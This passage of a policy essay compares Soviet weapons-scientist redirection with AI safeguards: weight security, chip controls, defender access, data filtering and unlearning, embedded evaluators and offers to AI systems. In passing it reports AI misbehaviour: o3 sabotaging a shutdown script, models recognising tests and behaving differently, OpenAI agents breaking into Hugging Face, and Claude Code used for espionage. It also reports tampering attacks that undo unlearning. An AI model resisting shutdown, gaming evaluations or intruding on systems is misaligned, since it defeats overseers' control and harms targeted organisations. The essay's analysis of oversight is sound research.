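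Two American senators, Todd Young and Mark Kelly, introduced a bill that would have the National Security Agency write guidance on preventing the theft of advanced AI models, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. Guidance would do more to help companies that already want better security than to persuade those that don't.

Even if a model's weights were perfectly secure, a hostile state could still use the model as a customer. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite Anthropic's disclosure that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to carry out 80% to 90% of an espionage campaign. The group attacked about thirty organisations and broke into roughly four. It needed only access to the service. A redirected physicist could also have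 advised a foreign programme in the evenings, but could not have helped many programmes at once, as a model can.

Weight security also does little to protect the knowledge that researchers carry. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) identify 44 ways in which an outsider could obtain a developer's methods. The experts they consulted thought that the routes that rely on people, such as recruiting an employee or listening to a careless one, were highly feasible for every class of attacker. The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the two highest levels, this could mean government-style vetting, isolated buildings and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

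Strict controls on staff begin to resemble life in a Soviet closed city, except that the researchers can resign. A company may find it easier to guard its model weights as closely as a warhead than to impose such controls on its staff. Redirection would therefore keep some value even if the weights became very difficult to steal.

### Controlling chips

A thief with stolen weights still needs chips to run them, and a state that wants to train its own model needs many more. Chip controls can therefore limit a buyer whom weight security has failed to stop. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that would go much further. Governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. Inspectors would look for hidden clusters by combining supply records, mandatory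 reports, electricity use, intelligence and tips from whistleblowers.

They consider this practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, few companies make them, and frontier development takes thousands of them. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10^22. The upper limit would be much easier to enforce than the lower one. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. The sixteen-chip cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations and eight years to match DeepSeek-R1's total. But it could reach 10^22 in about a week, so a small group could break the lower limit without attracting an inspector.

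Current controls on chips are much looser than those in the draft. Dodge and Hochberg describe a February 2025 case in which Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. The same article cites a Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents, which found at least eleven organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Customers of these services can use chips in another country without smuggling them. The charges and tenders show that people were trying to get round the controls, but not how much computing power they obtained.

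Chip control is more like guarding enriched uranium than redirecting scientists. It doesn't give anyone a better use for their skills, and it can work without the buyer's cooperation. It mainly affects large projects, and it can't restrict a model that has become small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip.

### Giving defenders a head start

The ISTC gave weapons scientists civilian projects. The closest peaceful use for an AI system that can break into computers is finding software flaws so that someone can fix them before an attacker uses them.

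In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. The oldest had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to the model instead of releasing it publicly. OpenAI's Daybreak programme follows a similar principle. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced requests about hacking, while Daybreak is meant to give defenders wider access with looser restrictions.

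The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends this combination of delaying broad access to capabilities that favour attackers and strengthening the use of AI in defence. Dodge and Hochberg object that Anthropic only delayed the spread of the offensive capability. They are right, but a delay is what the defenders need, provided it lasts long enough.

AISI's comparison put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones on cyberattack tasks. Suppose a new closed model finds 3,000 serious flaws and the software's maintainers can fix 400 a month. An attacker with an equally good open-weight model would find 1,400 flaws still unfixed after four months, or 200 after seven.

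The actual situation would be worse, because users are slow to install patches and attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox used this interval between publication and installation. The approach also suits software better than biology, where a defence such as a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a patch.

The number of flaws that Mythos Preview found is good evidence that the model could help defenders. But that number, like the ISTC's participation totals, does not measure how much harm the programme prevented. The developer must also decide who counts as a defender, which is difficult because a government agency that protects its own country's networks may also attack those of other countries.

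The main weakness in the comparison with redirection is that model files, unlike an engineer's working hours, can be used by many people at once. A bank that uses a model to check its software does not stop a thief from using another copy. Defensive use helps only by making targets harder to attack.

### Filtering, unlearning and deletion

A weapons scientist's skills can fade through disuse, but an AI model's do not, so developers who want a model to lack dangerous knowledge must prevent it from learning that knowledge or remove it afterwards.

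O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the first approach. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material about dangerous biology. The filtered models contained much less knowledge about biological threats and performed as well as the others on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on text about biological threats. The filtered models remained substantially resistant to this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments), or roughly 225 million words.

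Removing knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning, has worked less well. It usually means training the model further so that it stops giving answers on a chosen subject. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che and colleagues (2025) undid leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of further training. The steps in the two experiments are not directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge, whereas filtering had prevented the models from acquiring much of it.

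Filtering has a serious weakness of its own, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. A novice might not know what to supply, but a state laboratory with its own papers and specialists would, and redirection was mainly meant to stop that kind of buyer. The filtered models were also far smaller than the leading models, which might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. For cyberattacks, it is unclear what to filter, since finding a flaw to repair it takes almost the same knowledge as finding it to exploit it.

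Filtering matters most for open-weight models, because it is one of the few protections that remain after someone downloads the model. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) proposes four approaches to testing suited to open release and reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none. The review did not cover training data, but a developer that does not test for the risks of open release is unlikely to know whether its filters would hold.

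Deleting a model's weights would remove all the knowledge stored in them, provided that the owner found every copy. If nine of ten sites delete the file, the tenth still has the complete model, whereas losing nine people in ten would probably cripple a design team. Deletion won't work once a model has been public for even a few days. Even for a closed model, its effect may be temporary, since a company that keeps its training data, methods and chips can train another one.

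### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI pledged to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. This pledge is the nearest AI counterpart to the ISTC's site visits.

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why that is too late. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the danger may lie as much in how the company monitors the model as in the model itself. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo, which studies deception by AI systems, points out that a test of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the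 attack, which arose much earlier in development.

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risk but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

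METR has already used this access to estimate how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, which outsiders could not have done from released models alone. But Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence, which shows how much information can be lost to redaction.

OpenAI announced its arrangements a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Scale or terms |
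|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people; publishes without approval, subject to redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Narrow access; needs approval to publish |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months |
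| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In METR's entry, reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries things and receives a reward for success. These investigations are useful. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, far more than the public sees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of whether OpenAI's tests catch deception and manipulation, which an outsider with only the finished model would struggle to determine.

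But the terms give evaluators less access than an employee has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but concludes that it does not meet Sam Altman's pledge. Apollo cannot publish anything it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain such limits as essential.

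Evaluators' conversations with staff are the most contested part. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion with an employee the company has not approved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, added that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for such work yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

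The comparison with Russia suggests that this restriction matters. Much of what Western scientists learned at the institutes, including news of Iranian recruiters, came from talking to people, and an audit of documents would probably have missed it.

OpenAI's employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October the company dismissed three of them, and two, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. Outsiders cannot tell which side is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and such fear could limit an evaluation even if the dismissals were justified.

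Assessors are also short of time and staff. When METR and a colleague from another organisation investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, whose analysis was often wrong or incomplete. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites these limits and the new restrictions to argue that the assessments are not independent. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the restrictions the article describes also appear in announcements by OpenAI and Apollo.

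The ISTC's inspectors had financial leverage that AI evaluators lack. The governments that sent auditors to Sarov also paid for the projects there and could demand the money back. Anthropic, by contrast, will fund the work of Accenture, a consulting firm that it has named as an evaluator and with which it already has a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company with which they have other significant business. Non-profits that use their own funding avoid that conflict, but they have no grant to withdraw if a company denies them access.

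Both programmes are voluntary. The White House accord that the companies signed in September commits them to using outside evaluators but cannot force them to admit any. The Russian government also let inspectors in by choice and later changed its mind, but an international agreement at least required it to give six months' notice.

### Offers to AI systems

The most literal counterpart to redirection would be to offer AI systems themselves something in return for cooperation. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) proposes giving advanced systems the right to make contracts and own property. A system that can gain by trading with people would have less reason to work against them, just as a weapons physicist with a decent salary had less reason to offer his skills to a foreign government.

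The proposal requires AI systems to have fairly stable goals that a payment could serve, though not to be conscious, and the evidence for such goals is poor. Dodge and Hochberg cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which, in 79 of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it did so in all but 7 runs. Dodge and Hochberg treat the result as a sign that such systems are developing minds of their own. But the large drop in sabotage suggests that o3 was mostly trying to finish its task and had no settled wish to survive that anyone could bargain over.

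In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, partly out of concern for the models' possible welfare. This promise could count as a small offer, but it conflicts with deleting those models as a safety measure.

Copies make any larger bargain difficult. If a developer makes a deal with one copy of a model, it is unclear whether the thousands of others are bound by it or share in the compensation. Further training could change the goals that the compensation was meant to serve. The developer could also test the deal on many copies to find the smallest offer they would accept, which would give the model good reason to distrust it. A stolen copy would work for the thief regardless of what the original had agreed to.

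### The general-purpose objection

Dodge and Hochberg think that arms control is the wrong model for AI. Arms control counts and limits weapons, whereas a single AI model can draft a legal brief, write a fraudulent e-mail and help to design a protein, leaving nothing for an inspector to see. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat while American courts hold American companies to it. They also cite Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share nuclear technology for civilian purposes, because some of the people and technology involved ended up in weapons programmes.

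According to a note at the end of the article, Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section containing the technical argument, from ideas in a conversation with one of the authors. The section's factual claims therefore need checking, but the argument does not depend on who wrote it.

It is a strong argument against trying to police how people use a model. Scher and colleagues reply that inspectors need not follow every use if they can control what goes into building the next model. Chips are physical objects made in a few factories, and inspectors can count them. Nuclear inspectors do something similar with uranium, which also has civilian uses.

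Dodge and Hochberg accept part of this reply. They want much stricter export controls on chips, cloud access and talent, and cite estimates that the Western advantage in such inputs could last five to ten years. But a government that wants to deny chips to China has to know where the chips are, just as a treaty inspector would. The remaining disagreement is mostly political. It concerns whether China would admit inspectors and keep its word, and whether the United States should accept limits on itself. The article's case about China's likely conduct rests on history and suspicion, which justify demanding strong verification but do not show that it is impossible.

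Counting chips still answers only half of the objection. It could slow the training of more capable models, and monitoring might distinguish training from ordinary use in a large data centre. But a government cannot learn from a chip count what somebody is doing with a published model on a few chips at home.

| Function | Soviet measure | AI measure | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep expertise from dangerous buyers | Grants that made a foreign offer less tempting | Security for model weights | Does not cover published models, paying customers or researchers' knowledge |
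| Keep expertise from dangerous buyers | Controls on bomb material, alongside the grants | Export controls and monitoring of chips | Misses small clusters and is weak against rented chips |
| Give expertise a peaceful use | Civilian research projects | Early or less restricted access for defenders | Defensive use of one copy does not occupy the others |
| Let weapons skills lapse | None by design; retirement and changes of field | Filtering, unlearning and deletion | Users can supply filtered facts, retraining can restore unlearned ones, and copies survive deletion |
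| Give outsiders a view inside | Site visits, audits and joint research | Embedded evaluators | Companies set the terms and can withdraw consent |
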